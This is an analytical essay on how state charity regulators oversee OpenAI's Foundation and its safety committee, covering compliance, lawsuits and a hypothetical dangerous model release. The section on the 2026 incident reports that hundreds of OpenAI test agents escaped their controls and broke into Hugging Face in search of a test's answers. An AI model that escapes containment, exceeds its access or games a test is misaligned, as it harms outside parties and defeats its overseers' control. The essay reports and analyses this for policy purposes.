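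The states may now be able to oversee less of OpenAI's business than they could before the restructuring. Not For Private Gain points out that the nonprofit used to have management-level control of the whole business, so an attorney general supervising the nonprofit could in theory ask about any of it. The Foundation now controls safety decisions and board appointments, but not ordinary management. In exchange, the states got specific promises and regular meetings. They had made little visible use of their wider power, so this may have been a good trade.

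The second reading fits the text better. Apart from the vague promise about teenagers, the safety clauses specify who decides and which reasons count, but leave the decision to OpenAI. California's conditions on hospital sales went further, because an official could check whether an emergency department was open. But hospitals had been providing emergency care for decades, and nobody had a comparable list of what a safe AI model must do. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*, a spokesman for Jennings said such interventions were rare and usually concerned nonprofit hospitals.

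The first reading is still right about one important change. An attorney general can cite a rule that OpenAI's safety decisions must serve only the mission, whereas at Hershey he had only a deed about a school. If the committee approved a dangerous model because a delay would hurt the share price, the directors would have broken that rule, even if the risk thresholds allowed it. The attorney general would have a much weaker case if they sincerely but wrongly thought the model was safe.

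He would therefore need evidence of why the committee acted, and directors are unlikely to write down that they put sales ahead of safety. Not For Private Gain proposed that the states make the committee record its reasons at the time of each important decision, but the California memorandum does not require this.

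## How the states responded to OpenAI's 2026 security incident

Nine months after the restructuring, OpenAI lost control of AI agents it was testing. Over roughly two and a half days, about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents got into five customer datasets. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

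OpenAI had some warning. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that on June 27 OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack, and by then Hugging Face had made it public.

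None of these operating decisions was about releasing a product, but the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees testing as well as releases.

### What the safety committee is known to have done

Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said nobody had resisted when the committee used its authority.

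This is good evidence against Weissman's claim that the nonprofit's control is illusory, since a committee that can delay a model has real influence over the business. But Kolter's testimony, as Not For Private Gain describes it, leaves out when and why the committee asked for the delays. The committee had its powers before October 2025, so some of the delays may have come before the agreements with California and Delaware. A delay of a few days to finish a test would also be much weaker evidence than one of several months that cost OpenAI sales.

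Much less is known about the committee's part in the July incident. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the company's investigation, which ought to establish whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes. The committee would therefore partly be overseeing an inquiry into itself. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, published a separate investigation in August, but it examined how the agents had behaved.

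If the committee never heard about the earlier escapes, the main failure was in how information reached it, and its power to say no was useless because nobody asked for its approval. If it knew and let the tests continue, an attorney general could examine whether its members had broken the mission-only rule, perhaps because they worried about falling behind competitors.

The committee may also lack the staff to find such problems. Its members are part-time directors. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and by September it had no chief executive and no publicly known staff for overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial that the public benefit corporation "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". That is an odd description of a nonprofit whose committee can stop the company's models, though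 he had been asked about research staff and may not have meant to describe the committee's role.

#### Paul Christiano's appointment

On September 9 the Foundation added Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Foundation says that in that role he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations.

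He attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer, so he is the second director, after Kolter, to sit on the Foundation's board alone. The restructuring agreements required a second such director by late October 2026. *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that his appointment met this requirement but suggests it was a public-relations move during an uproar over safety.

The attorneys general can take credit for the seat, since OpenAI had promised before the incident to fill it. But the agreements did not require a safety expert, and the two directors who had joined in July were the heads of a bank and a financial company. The incident may well have influenced the Foundation's choice. Christiano can judge better than most directors whether a test is dangerous, but nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still also serve the company.

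### How far OpenAI has kept its promises

Not For Private Gain went through 20 of the commitments in the restructuring agreements in September, before Christiano's appointment. Grouping its verdicts gives this result:

| Verdict | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The Foundation still appoints the company's directors, and the committee can delay models |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | The committee's approval right, meetings with the attorneys general, notice of major changes |
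| Partially compliant | 1 | Protection of teenagers |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Safety decisions based only on the mission, resources for the Foundation, a majority of independent directors |
| Uncertain or not yet due | 3 | Committees of independent directors, a second director for the Foundation alone, a public report on the mission |

The eight "presumed" verdicts mostly mean there was no public sign of a breach. For example, outsiders can't check whether the contract behind the committee's approval right is still in force, but California's attorney general must receive a copy. The group's assessment is therefore a better guide to what the public can check than to what the regulators know.

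The most serious doubt concerns the rule that directors may consider only the mission in safety decisions. Not For Private Gain accepts that the rule is in the company's charter, but argues that the July incident calls into question whether OpenAI follows it. The evidence for a breach is thin. The rule limits directors' reasons, which a bad outcome does not reveal. It also applies to directors, but employees appear to have made the known decisions to continue and resume testing. An attorney general would have to show that the directors took part in those decisions or failed to supervise the people who made them.

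The doubt about resources is easier to support, because no oversight staff are publicly known. But if the Foundation never asked for help, the company may have kept its promise to lend staff, and the Foundation's directors may have neglected their own duty.

The group says six of the ten directors at the time had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Two, for instance, ran companies that were OpenAI customers. The agreements let the company's own board decide whether such a tie compromises a director's independence, so a state would have trouble proving a breach.

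After introducing parental controls, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. Child-safety experts and Florida's attorney general say its protections are inadequate, but the promise about teenagers is too vague to settle the dispute.

#### The missing mission report

The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. None had appeared when Not For Private Gain wrote its assessment, and none is known to have appeared by early December 2026, more than 13 months after the restructuring closed. The posts on OpenAI's *Recent news* from around the anniversary don't include one.

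OpenAI might argue that the year runs from some other date, or that one of its other publications counts. If neither argument holds, this is probably the simplest breach for a state to prove, since a judge would not need to know anything about AI safety. The remedy would be modest, because a court could order OpenAI to publish a report but could not easily ensure that it was candid.

#### OpenAI's answers

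OpenAI is not known to have replied to the group's verdicts, but it has responded publicly to the incident itself. In a report on August 26, it accepted that its experimental models had got around the controls meant to isolate them. It said it was building more isolated test environments, tightening internet access and adding monitoring. It also slowed some training and paused work that did not meet its new security standard.

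On November 16, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, had begun to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. These assessments may prove more useful than anything in the state agreements, because the assessors understand the technology. But the California memorandum doesn't require them, so the state's attorney general could not use it to make OpenAI continue them.

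### States that do not supervise the Foundation

Several states had started to act against OpenAI before July, although they had no part in the restructuring and no special authority over its nonprofit.

Florida sued OpenAI on June 1 over harm it blames on ChatGPT, including suicides, mass shootings and fraud. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, the complaint has ten counts and names five OpenAI organisations and Sam Altman personally. The state is seeking penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The OpenAI Foundation is one of the five, but the Attorney General relies on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and on common law. Florida could make such claims against any company that sells a product there.

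Eleven days later, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served a subpoena on OpenAI for a coalition of 42 states, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026). *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reported that the coalition is investigating user safety, data practices and the protection of children.

After the attack on Hugging Face, 15 attorneys general led by Iowa's wrote to Altman on August 3. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that they told OpenAI to keep everything related to the intrusion.

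Alabama went further on August 24, when Attorney General Steve Marshall announced a subpoena over what he called OpenAI's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). Six of its 16 requests repeated the August letter almost word for word. One of the 16 was for the name of everyone at OpenAI who had raised a safety concern, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. OpenAI told reporters that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would give the authorities a technical report.

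Alabama issued the subpoena under a section of its consumer-protection law, but the subpoena defines "OpenAI" to include the Foundation, its subsidiaries and their board members (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). A request for OpenAI's records therefore covers records that the Foundation's directors hold. This allowed Alabama, which has no role in supervising the nonprofit, to ask what those directors knew, and it had done so, at least formally, before California announced its own investigation.

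Alabama's position is weaker in other respects. Its attorney general would have to connect OpenAI's conduct to deceptive or unfair trade practices covered by state law. He could not ask a court to replace the Foundation's directors for neglecting its mission.

The federal government has also relied on consumer law. In October the Federal Trade Commission sent formal demands for documents to both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. The commission could do so even though Anthropic has no charitable parent for a foundation regulator to supervise.

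| Date in 2026 | Authority | Action | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1 | Florida | Lawsuit | Harm from ChatGPT |
| June 12 | New York, for 42 states | Subpoena | User safety, data and children |
| August 3 | Fifteen states, led by Iowa | Letter | Records of the July attack |
| August 24 | Alabama | Subpoena | The July attack |
| September 30 | California | Subpoena | The July attack and OpenAI's security |
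| October 14 | Federal Trade Commission | Demands for documents | Safety incidents, privacy and safeguards |
| By November 2 | Delaware | Subpoena | The July attack |
| November 16 | California | Lawsuit | Testing, monitoring and safety claims |

### Delaware's subpoena

Delaware's subpoena could be the most important of these for supervising foundations, because Delaware's attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries. But her department also enforces consumer-protection law, and it is unclear which of her powers she used, so the subpoena might resemble Alabama's.

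The indirect evidence on whether this was an inquiry under charity law is inconclusive. When Jennings accepted the restructuring, she described holding OpenAI to its safety responsibilities as a continuing duty, and a charity-law inquiry would fit that. But Baker describes the recipient as "the company behind ChatGPT", and an inquiry into whether the Foundation's directors had done their duty would more naturally start with the Foundation.

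If Jennings did use her authority over charities, she would be investigating product safety on the basis of a foundation's purpose, which no German or Danish authority is known to have done. But a subpoena only obtains information. She might find that the committee did its job, or decide that consumer law offers a better remedy.

### California's investigation and lawsuit

In California, Bonta opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30. Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Bonta wanted more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they posed.

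The two sides disagree about how much OpenAI cooperated. In the complaint, the California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of answering with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI did tell the office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with the office and would continue to do so.

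Bonta sued on November 16. He alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it knew to be flawed, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. He blames a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety.

Bonta's suit fits Brody's prediction that elected officials will take up cases that alarm the public. It fits less well with her account of parochialism, which might have suggested that he would go easy on a large local employer.

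#### The law behind the complaint

The caption cites the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public-nuisance law. Public-nuisance law lets the state act against conduct that interferes with rights shared by a community such as, traditionally, blocking a road or polluting a river.

The complaint's caption and opening paragraphs do not mention the memorandum, the charitable mission or the Safety and Security Committee. The complaint introduces OpenAI as "a leading artificial intelligence business" and says that AI companies must act safely "like any business". It also refers to the Foundation and the company together as "OpenAI". A claim under charity law would normally have to distinguish between them, because the main question would be whether the Foundation's directors had supervised the company properly.

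The state could still, in principle, point to a breach of a charitable duty, because a practice can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it breaks another law. But the claim would be for unfair competition, with the remedies that the Unfair Competition Law provides.

#### What California wants and how OpenAI responded

California is asking the court to:

- order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices
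- order it to abate, meaning end, the alleged public nuisance
- impose penalties of $2,500 on each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law
- make OpenAI return money it obtained improperly and give up profits from the violations.

An order to abate the nuisance could considerably affect how OpenAI operates. For example, a judge might forbid it from testing models with strong hacking abilities without continuous monitoring. But none of these remedies targets the Foundation's control of the company.

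Pusateri told Boone that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He cited the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and its stronger safeguards. The complaint has some merit, since models from Anthropic and Meta also broke into other organisations' systems during testing. But Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident the most serious, partly because so many agents worked together and because OpenAI had found an early sign of the problem and failed to fix it.

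Pusateri's objection would be much weaker against a claim based on the memorandum, because Anthropic and Meta never promised California that a charity's committee would oversee their safety decisions. Bonta gave up this argument by suing OpenAI under laws that apply equally to its competitors.

### Why Bonta did not rely on charity law

Bonta is not known to have publicly explained his choice. Possible reasons are that consumer and nuisance claims are easier to prove, that they carry penalties, that his powers over charities are weak, or that he is saving charity claims for later. Several of these could be true.

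#### Easier proof

The state would need different evidence for each kind of claim:

| Claim | What the state would have to show |
|---|---|
| Unfair competition | For example, that OpenAI's statements about its safeguards were likely to mislead the public |
| Public nuisance | That its testing interfered substantially and unreasonably with rights many people share |
| Breach of the memorandum | That OpenAI broke a particular clause |
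| Breach of charitable duty | That the Foundation's directors failed in their own duties, for example by putting profit ahead of the mission |

Bonta could build much of an unfair-competition case from public material. OpenAI had told the public that it tested models under strict control, and its own report later described how that control failed. He would not have to prove that anyone intended to deceive.

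A case against the directors would be much harder. Delaware law generally requires a plaintiff alleging poor oversight to show that directors made no good-faith attempt to monitor a serious risk, or consciously ignored warnings. Bonta would need the committee's minutes and messages to show either. If OpenAI gave him as little as he alleges, he probably didn't have them.

This explanation doesn't fit very well with one clause of the memorandum, which requires OpenAI to give the attorney general timely information about its operations. If OpenAI refused to describe the other incidents, as Bonta alleges, he may have had a fairly simple claim for breach of that clause. But winning it would only have got him the information, and he may have thought he could get the same records through the lawsuit.

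#### Penalties

The memorandum has no fines, so money might have been a reason to use consumer law. How much money depends on what a court counts as a violation. If it counted only the 80 or so losses of control, the penalty would be

80 × $2,500 × 2 defendants = $400,000,

which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted each customer whom OpenAI had misled, and there were a million of them, the penalty would be

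1,000,000 × $2,500 × 2 = $5 billion.

The claim for profits could also be large, although the state would have to show which profits came from the violations.

Another California law, Senate Bill 53 on the safety of advanced AI, had higher penalties of up to $1 million each time a developer broke its own published safety framework. Eighty violations could have brought up to $80 million in penalties. But Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI's framework under this law mostly covers models it has released to outside users. The agents in July were running on experimental models, so a claim under the law might well have failed.

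Penalties also conflict with Bonta's duty to protect charitable assets. A penalty on the Foundation would come out of money meant for charity, and a penalty on the company would reduce the value of the Foundation's shares. Not For Private Gain estimates that the Foundation's stake may have fallen from 26% to about 22% after a funding round in March 2026. On those figures, a $1 billion penalty on the company would cost the Foundation between $220 million and $260 million. An attorney general who cared only about preserving the Foundation's assets would not have asked for such penalties.

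#### Weak powers over charities

In a May 2025 letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) referred to unresolved arguments about the scope of his authority and about whether California or Delaware law applied. One of these arguments concerned the internal affairs doctrine, under which the law of the state where a corporation was formed governs its directors' duties. The Foundation is a Delaware corporation, so if Bonta accused its directors of failing in their duties, OpenAI could spend months arguing about which state's law applies and which attorney general should decide.

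Consumer law largely avoids this argument, because California can regulate how any company does business with Californians. Bonta's lawyers must also have known that attorneys general had failed to win a ruling on the purpose theory in the hospital cases.

But Bonta's choice of statute is weak evidence that he doubted his powers. States ordinarily sue technology companies under consumer law, so he might have used it even if he had thought a charity claim would succeed. Florida and Alabama used it too, and they had no agreement with OpenAI to rely on instead.

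#### Charity claims held in reserve

Bonta kept all his rights when he signed the memorandum, and he can still investigate the Foundation as a charity. He has received many requests to do so, including one from a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI. In a press release from the Economic Security Project, the coalition urged him to revisit the agreement and examine whether the Foundation was keeping its promises. *OpenAI Report Card* alleges self-dealing, including a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, and reports that Altman and another director held shares in Cerebras. Regulators have always been able to pursue self-dealing, so Bonta would not need the purpose theory to investigate these allegations.

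His decision to sue the Foundation is weak evidence that charity claims will follow. Florida also sued the Foundation, which it does not supervise. Lawyers often name every organisation that might control a business or own its assets, so that no defendant can blame an absent one. Naming the Foundation may still matter, because as a defendant it will probably have to produce documents that could show what the committee knew and why it acted.

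Of these explanations, easier proof has the most support, because the complaint relies on what OpenAI said and did and hardly at all on why the directors acted. It is also consistent with Bonta holding back charity claims, since he could use the documents he obtains to decide whether he has a case against the directors. But if he settles this suit, OpenAI will almost certainly ask him to give up any other claims over the same events, including those he could have brought as the Foundation's regulator.

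## Whether a charity regulator could enforce restraint in releasing AI

A charity claim over the attack on Hugging Face would concern harm that has already happened. Stopping a dangerous release is harder, because the regulator has to act between the decision to release a model and the release itself, and the two may be only days apart.

Suppose a foundation controls an AI developer, and the foundation's charter commits it to AI that is safe and benefits everyone. The company can't release a model unless the safety committee of the foundation's board approves. On June 1 the company's safety staff warn the committee that a new model can break into hospital computers, and that users can easily get round its safeguards. They ask for eight weeks to fix the problem. The managers answer that the safeguards are good enough and that a competitor will release a similar model in July. On June 4 the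 committee approves the model for release on June 14, and the regulator objects.

### The release in California

If the foundation had agreed to the same terms as OpenAI, the attorney general would get no advance notice of the release. He might hear about it at a quarterly meeting with the company, but if the meetings are 91 days apart and unrelated to the release schedule, the chance that one falls in the ten days after the committee's vote is 10/91, or about 11%. Someone at the meeting would also have to mention the warning. He is more likely to learn of the warning from an employee or a journalist, perhaps after the release.

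Say an employee sends the attorney general the warning and the committee's minutes on June 5. He can't give the foundation orders himself, so he has to persuade a judge. She would ask whether the committee had acted in good faith and considered only the mission, as OpenAI's terms require, not whether the release was wise. If the minutes show that members worried about lost sales, the state has a good case. If the members questioned the staff and concluded that the model would help more patients than it endangered, she would probably leave their decision alone, even if most experts disagreed with it.

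The managers' remark about the competitor would be hard to classify. It could mean that the company would lose customers by waiting, which the committee may not consider. It could also be an argument about the mission: that waiting would protect nobody, since hospitals would face the same danger from the competitor's model in July. Minutes that said only "competitor release expected in July" would fit both readings.

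Even if the state won, the judge would be unlikely to ban the model. She would more likely tell the committee to decide again without considering profits, and the committee could then approve the same release for reasons other than profit. The state would have gained some delay and a clearer record of why the committee acted.

### The release in Denmark and Germany

The Danish Business Authority would not get advance notice either, because a foundation needs its consent only for extraordinary transactions. Once the authority heard about the warning, it could demand an explanation from the foundation. It could also, without going to court first, order the board to correct a breach of the charter.

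The breach would be harder to prove in Denmark than in California. Danish law requires the board to serve the foundation's purpose and interests, and those interests can include the value of its company. Unless the charter prohibited considering sales, the committee could openly say that it had done so. The authority would probably ask for an explanation and make a recommendation. It might remove directors months later if their answers were poor.

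In North Rhine-Westphalia, the foundation authority could demand the committee's papers if there were signs of a breach. It could then object to the approval as contrary to the founder's will, which would bar the board from carrying it out. In theory, this is the quickest way to stop the release, since the company needs the approval and the authority can act without a judge.

An official would have only a few days to decide whether the board's approval was unlawful or only unwise. If the founder had written into the charter that no model may be released while the safety staff object, the official could check the board's vote against that rule. The words "safe and benefits everyone" would give much less guidance, and an official who relied on them could be accused of replacing the board's judgement with the state's.

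| | California | Denmark | North Rhine-Westphalia |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator learns before the release | Whatever comes up at a quarterly meeting | Nothing as a matter of routine | Nothing as a matter of routine |
| Standard of review | Did the committee act in good faith and consider only the mission? | Did the directors breach the Act or the charter? | Did the decision contradict the founder's will or the law? |
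| Whom it can order | Nobody, without a court | The foundation's board | The foundation's board |
| Likely remedy | A negotiated delay, or a court order to decide again | A request for an explanation, and perhaps removal later | A demand for documents, and perhaps an objection |

### Which remedies could work in time

An American attorney general can ask a court for several remedies against a charity's directors:

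- an accounting, in which they must report what they did with the charity's property and justify it
- an injunction, which orders them to do something or to stop, and which a judge can grant temporarily before a trial
- damages, which they pay to the charity for losses that their breach caused
- removal, after which the court or the charity replaces them
- enforcement of an agreement, which makes the charity keep a promise to the state.

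Only an injunction, or a similarly quick order to enforce an agreement, could stop the release on June 14. In the Hershey case, the court granted an injunction 12 days after the attorney general asked for it. At that pace, a request on June 5 would produce an order on June 17, three days after the release. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order faster, sometimes within a day, but the state would need convincing evidence about the model almost immediately.

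How much a late order could achieve depends on how the company releases the model. If it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can copy them and no court can get them back. That would strengthen the state's case for an injunction, because the Hershey court also took into account that nobody could undo a completed sale. If the company keeps the model on its own servers and sells access, a judge could still make it switch the model off in July. That would be too late for hospitals that hackers had already attacked, but it would help others.

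In this case the committee voted, so the company followed the procedure. An agreement would be easy to enforce if the company had ignored the committee. The California Attorney General's memorandum with OpenAI also says that the Foundation's board "shall cause" the Foundation to carry out its charitable purpose. The state could therefore present a failure to serve that purpose as a breach of contract. It would still have to prove the failure, but the argument about which court should hear the case might be simpler.

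Damages are a poor remedy here because they compensate the charity, not the hospitals. If the early release adds $2 billion to the company's value and the foundation owns 26% of the shares, the foundation gains $520 million, and its directors have caused it no financial loss to repay. Damages would matter only if lawsuits or a scandal later cost the company more than it had gained.

Removal is slow, but it could change how a committee handles later models. Minnesota's attorney general asked a court to remove the Otto Bremer trustees in 2020, and the judge ruled in 2022. Brody mentions a milder measure. In a dispute over HealthPartners, a Minnesota health-care nonprofit, the attorney general wanted to put a particular person on the board, and the court made that person a special administrator instead. At an AI foundation, an administrator with the right to attend committee meetings could have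 told the regulator about the staff's warning on June 1.

An accounting would also come too late for this release, though directors might take more care if they expected to explain their vote to a judge. The threat of a lawsuit could be more useful than any of these remedies. If the attorney general called on June 5 to say he would sue, the committee might well agree to wait a few weeks.

### Staff and outside experts

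The best national figures on charity regulation staff are old. Columbia Law School and the Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, surveyed state charity offices in 2013 and 2014 and published the results in 2016. They counted 355 charity regulators nationwide, including accountants, investigators and support staff.

| Full-time staff for charities | Number of jurisdictions | Share |
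|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 | 15 | 31% |
| 1 to 2.9 | 10 | 21% |
| 3 to 4.9 | 7 | 15% |
| 5 to 9.9 | 7 | 15% |
| 10 or more | 9 | 19% |

There seems to be no newer national count. The survey kept the offices anonymous, so it doesn't show whether California's or Delaware's was among the larger ones. In interviews, 62% of the offices named fundraising abuses as one of their most common areas of enforcement, and 36% named governance. The technology training that some offices gave their staff covered subjects such as databases, internet research and social media.

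These numbers understate how strong the offices would be in a large case. Most attorneys general borrow lawyers from other divisions, such as consumer protection, and a dispute with a leading AI developer would be important enough to justify that. But borrowed lawyers can't watch a company between disputes. A later Urban Institute brief using the same data found that staffing was related to how much outreach and enforcement an office did.

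Small offices also have good reason to avoid court. In the survey, 98% said they used correspondence, 88% settlements and 79% injunctions or similar litigation. Cindy Lott, one of the researchers, told Nonprofit Quarterly that officials would "almost always rather help improve" a charity if they could do it quietly. A quiet approach would suit the telephone call on June 5, but it would be less useful if the committee refused to wait.

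A regulator could hire experts to fill part of the gap, though the restructuring is not an encouraging example. Delaware hired lawyers and bankers as advisers, and its review still took more than a year from October 9, 2024, according to the Delaware Department of Justice. In the hypothetical release, a regulator would have ten days to complete its review.

California's attorney general can recover the cost of consultants and experts from the defendants in a charitable trust enforcement action, according to Public.Law's *CA Gov't Code Section 12598*. This makes money less of an obstacle than it would be under the memorandum alone, which requires OpenAI's Foundation to pay for experts only when the state reviews structural decisions. But a court has to order the recovery, so the state must pay the experts first, and it can't use the rule to fund a permanent team to test new releases.

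A good team with access to the model might confirm within days that the model could break into a hospital's network. The team would need to have a contract, security clearance from the company and somewhere safe to run the test before the warning arrived. The outside organisations that already assess OpenAI's models would be obvious candidates, but the company might become less open with them if they also worked for the state.

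Experts would help less with the decision itself. They could tell a judge how easily users can get round the safeguards. But the founder gave the directors the job of judging whether eight weeks of extra safety is worth eight weeks without the model's medical benefits.

### Elections, jobs and tax revenue

An elected attorney general has a strong incentive to act once the public is frightened. If hackers used the model to shut down a hospital, suing its developer would be popular. But on June 5 almost nobody has heard about the warning, so the attorney general would get little credit for preventing an attack that might never have happened, and the company could blame him for the delay.

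Elections may therefore lead an attorney general to act too late. The record at OpenAI fits this. The two states wrote to its board about children after a teenager died, and opened investigations of its security after the attack on Hugging Face. The restructuring is a partial exception, because OpenAI needed something from the states, which gave them a reason to negotiate before any particular disaster.

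The company's value to the state could make an attorney general even more cautious. According to California's memorandum, OpenAI generates thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars of economic benefit for the state each year. An eight-week delay would eliminate few of those jobs. But a company that expected repeated delays might threaten to expand elsewhere, and an attorney general who wanted to become governor would take that threat seriously.

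Delaware has fewer of OpenAI's jobs to protect, so its attorney general might find it easier to object. However, Delaware earns a lot from companies that incorporate there, and it would not want them to think that its officials interfere in product decisions. The Danish and German officials who supervise foundations aren't elected, so they have less reason to seek publicity or to take on a large employer when the law is uncertain.

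Two regulators may also disagree. Brody describes Health Midwest, a nonprofit hospital group in the Kansas City area, which agreed to sell its assets for $1.125 billion. The attorneys general of Missouri and Kansas both sued to remove its board. They settled by dividing the proceeds between two new foundations, one in each state. California and Delaware couldn't divide an AI release that way. If one accepted the committee's explanation and the other did not, the company would have to wait for a court or persuade the second state.

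### Who else could go to court

If the attorney general did nothing, someone else might sue to enforce the foundation's purpose. Elon Musk sued OpenAI as a donor in August 2024, months before California's attorney general refused to let him sue in the state's name. He had given about $38 million and argued that OpenAI had broken a promise to remain a nonprofit and share its technology openly.

His case produced a useful ruling on standing, the right to bring a claim. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers held that Musk could sue both as the person who created the alleged trust and because he had a special interest in it. She relied on two California cases:

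- In *Holt* (1964), the state's supreme court let trustees sue over a charitable trust, which previously only the attorney general could do. It saw no reason against "supplementing the Attorney General's power".
- In *L.B. Research* (2005), an appeals court let a donor sue over a professorship it had paid for at the University of California, Los Angeles.

OpenAI replied that Musk had given much of the money through donor-advised funds, accounts whose sponsors legally own what donors put in. The judge did not think this ended Musk's interest, because the funds had paid OpenAI on his advice.

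Musk lost anyway, because an advisory jury found after two hours of deliberation that he had waited too long to sue, and the judge accepted its verdict, according to DW. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she dismissed the charitable-trust claim as untimely. The jury had answered only the questions about time limits, and Musk said he would appeal (The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026)). The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust.

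The ruling on standing could still help a donor in the invented case, though it comes from a federal trial court interpreting California law, and other courts need not follow it. Under the older common law, a donor could sue only if they had reserved the right to sue when making the gift. A donor who gave money on the written condition that no model be released over the safety staff's objection would have a clearer claim than a regulator relying on the charter. A claim based on a vague understanding would be much weaker. The judge left for trial the question of whether Musk had attached any conditions to his gifts.

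Donors can have mixed motives too. Musk, for example, runs a competing AI business, and a competitor with standing could sue to enforce a charity's purpose in order to delay a rival's product. An attorney general may be slow or political but doesn't have that commercial interest.

A committee member who had lost the vote might be a better plaintiff. Under *Holt*, people have a stronger claim to sue if they are few in number and responsible for running the charity. The member would also have known about the warning from June 1 and could ask a court for an injunction the day after the vote. But OpenAI's Foundation is a Delaware corporation, so its lawyers would argue that Delaware law decides who may sue. The employees who wrote the warning would have a weaker claim than the member, and ordinary members of the public would have almost none. They would do best to tell a director or the attorney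 general.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, also gives people without a financial stake some control over its board. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees and holds a special class of stock that lets it elect directors. This right was to grow in stages to cover a majority of the board, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that a public benefit corporation may consider the public interest, but its directors don't answer directly to the public. The trust was meant to help address this lack of direct accountability.

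There is no public sign that a charity regulator supervises the trust. It is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, so its trustees serve a purpose, which need not be charitable, rather than particular beneficiaries. If the purpose is charitable, Delaware's attorney general could ordinarily enforce it. But the trustees are supposed to see that Anthropic combines profit with its mission, which is a reason to doubt that a court would treat the trust as a charity. If the trust is not a charity, only people whom the trust agreement or Delaware law allows to sue could hold the trustees to their purpose.

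Suppose Anthropic's board had approved the hypothetical release. The trustees could vote to replace directors. They are also entitled to advance notice of certain important board actions, so they might learn more beforehand than California's attorney general would about OpenAI. But if the trustees did nothing, a charity regulator would probably have no power to make them act.

### Charity supervision and direct safety law

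A safety law applies to a developer because of what the developer makes, regardless of who owns it. The closest example is California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which lets the attorney general seek penalties from large developers that break their own published safety frameworks. The law does not require developers to get the state's permission before a release.

| | Charity supervision | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
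| Standard | The charitable purpose, and at OpenAI the rule about considering only the mission | The developer's own published framework |
| Speed | A court could stop a release, if the regulator heard about it in time | Penalties follow a breach |
| Expertise | Lawyers who mostly handle fundraising and governance | The same attorney general, but with a more definite text to apply |
| Coverage of rivals | Only developers with a charitable parent | Large developers generally |

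SB 53's standard is easier to apply. If the framework in the invented case required the safety staff to sign off on every release, the state would only have to show that the signature was missing. But developers write their own frameworks, which weakens the standard. According to Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), OpenAI published a "Frontier Governance Framework" in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and with European rules. The group considers it a weaker version of OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework. The newer document omits the older one's provision for OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches critical capabilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, or AI research. It also replaces a commitment to work with outside testers with the statement that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input".

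Neither charity law nor SB 53 works quickly. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would hardly deter a company that expected to earn $1 billion by releasing a model eight weeks early. Charity law has a small advantage because it lets the regulator ask for an order before the release.

Charity law does worst on coverage. If California made the invented company wait until August, the competitor would still release its own model in July, and the attorney general would have no charitable purpose to enforce against it. The delay would give hospitals a few more weeks to repair their software, which could be valuable, but the delayed company would lose customers to a developer that might be less careful. A safety law that held both companies to the same standard would avoid this.

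### Using both

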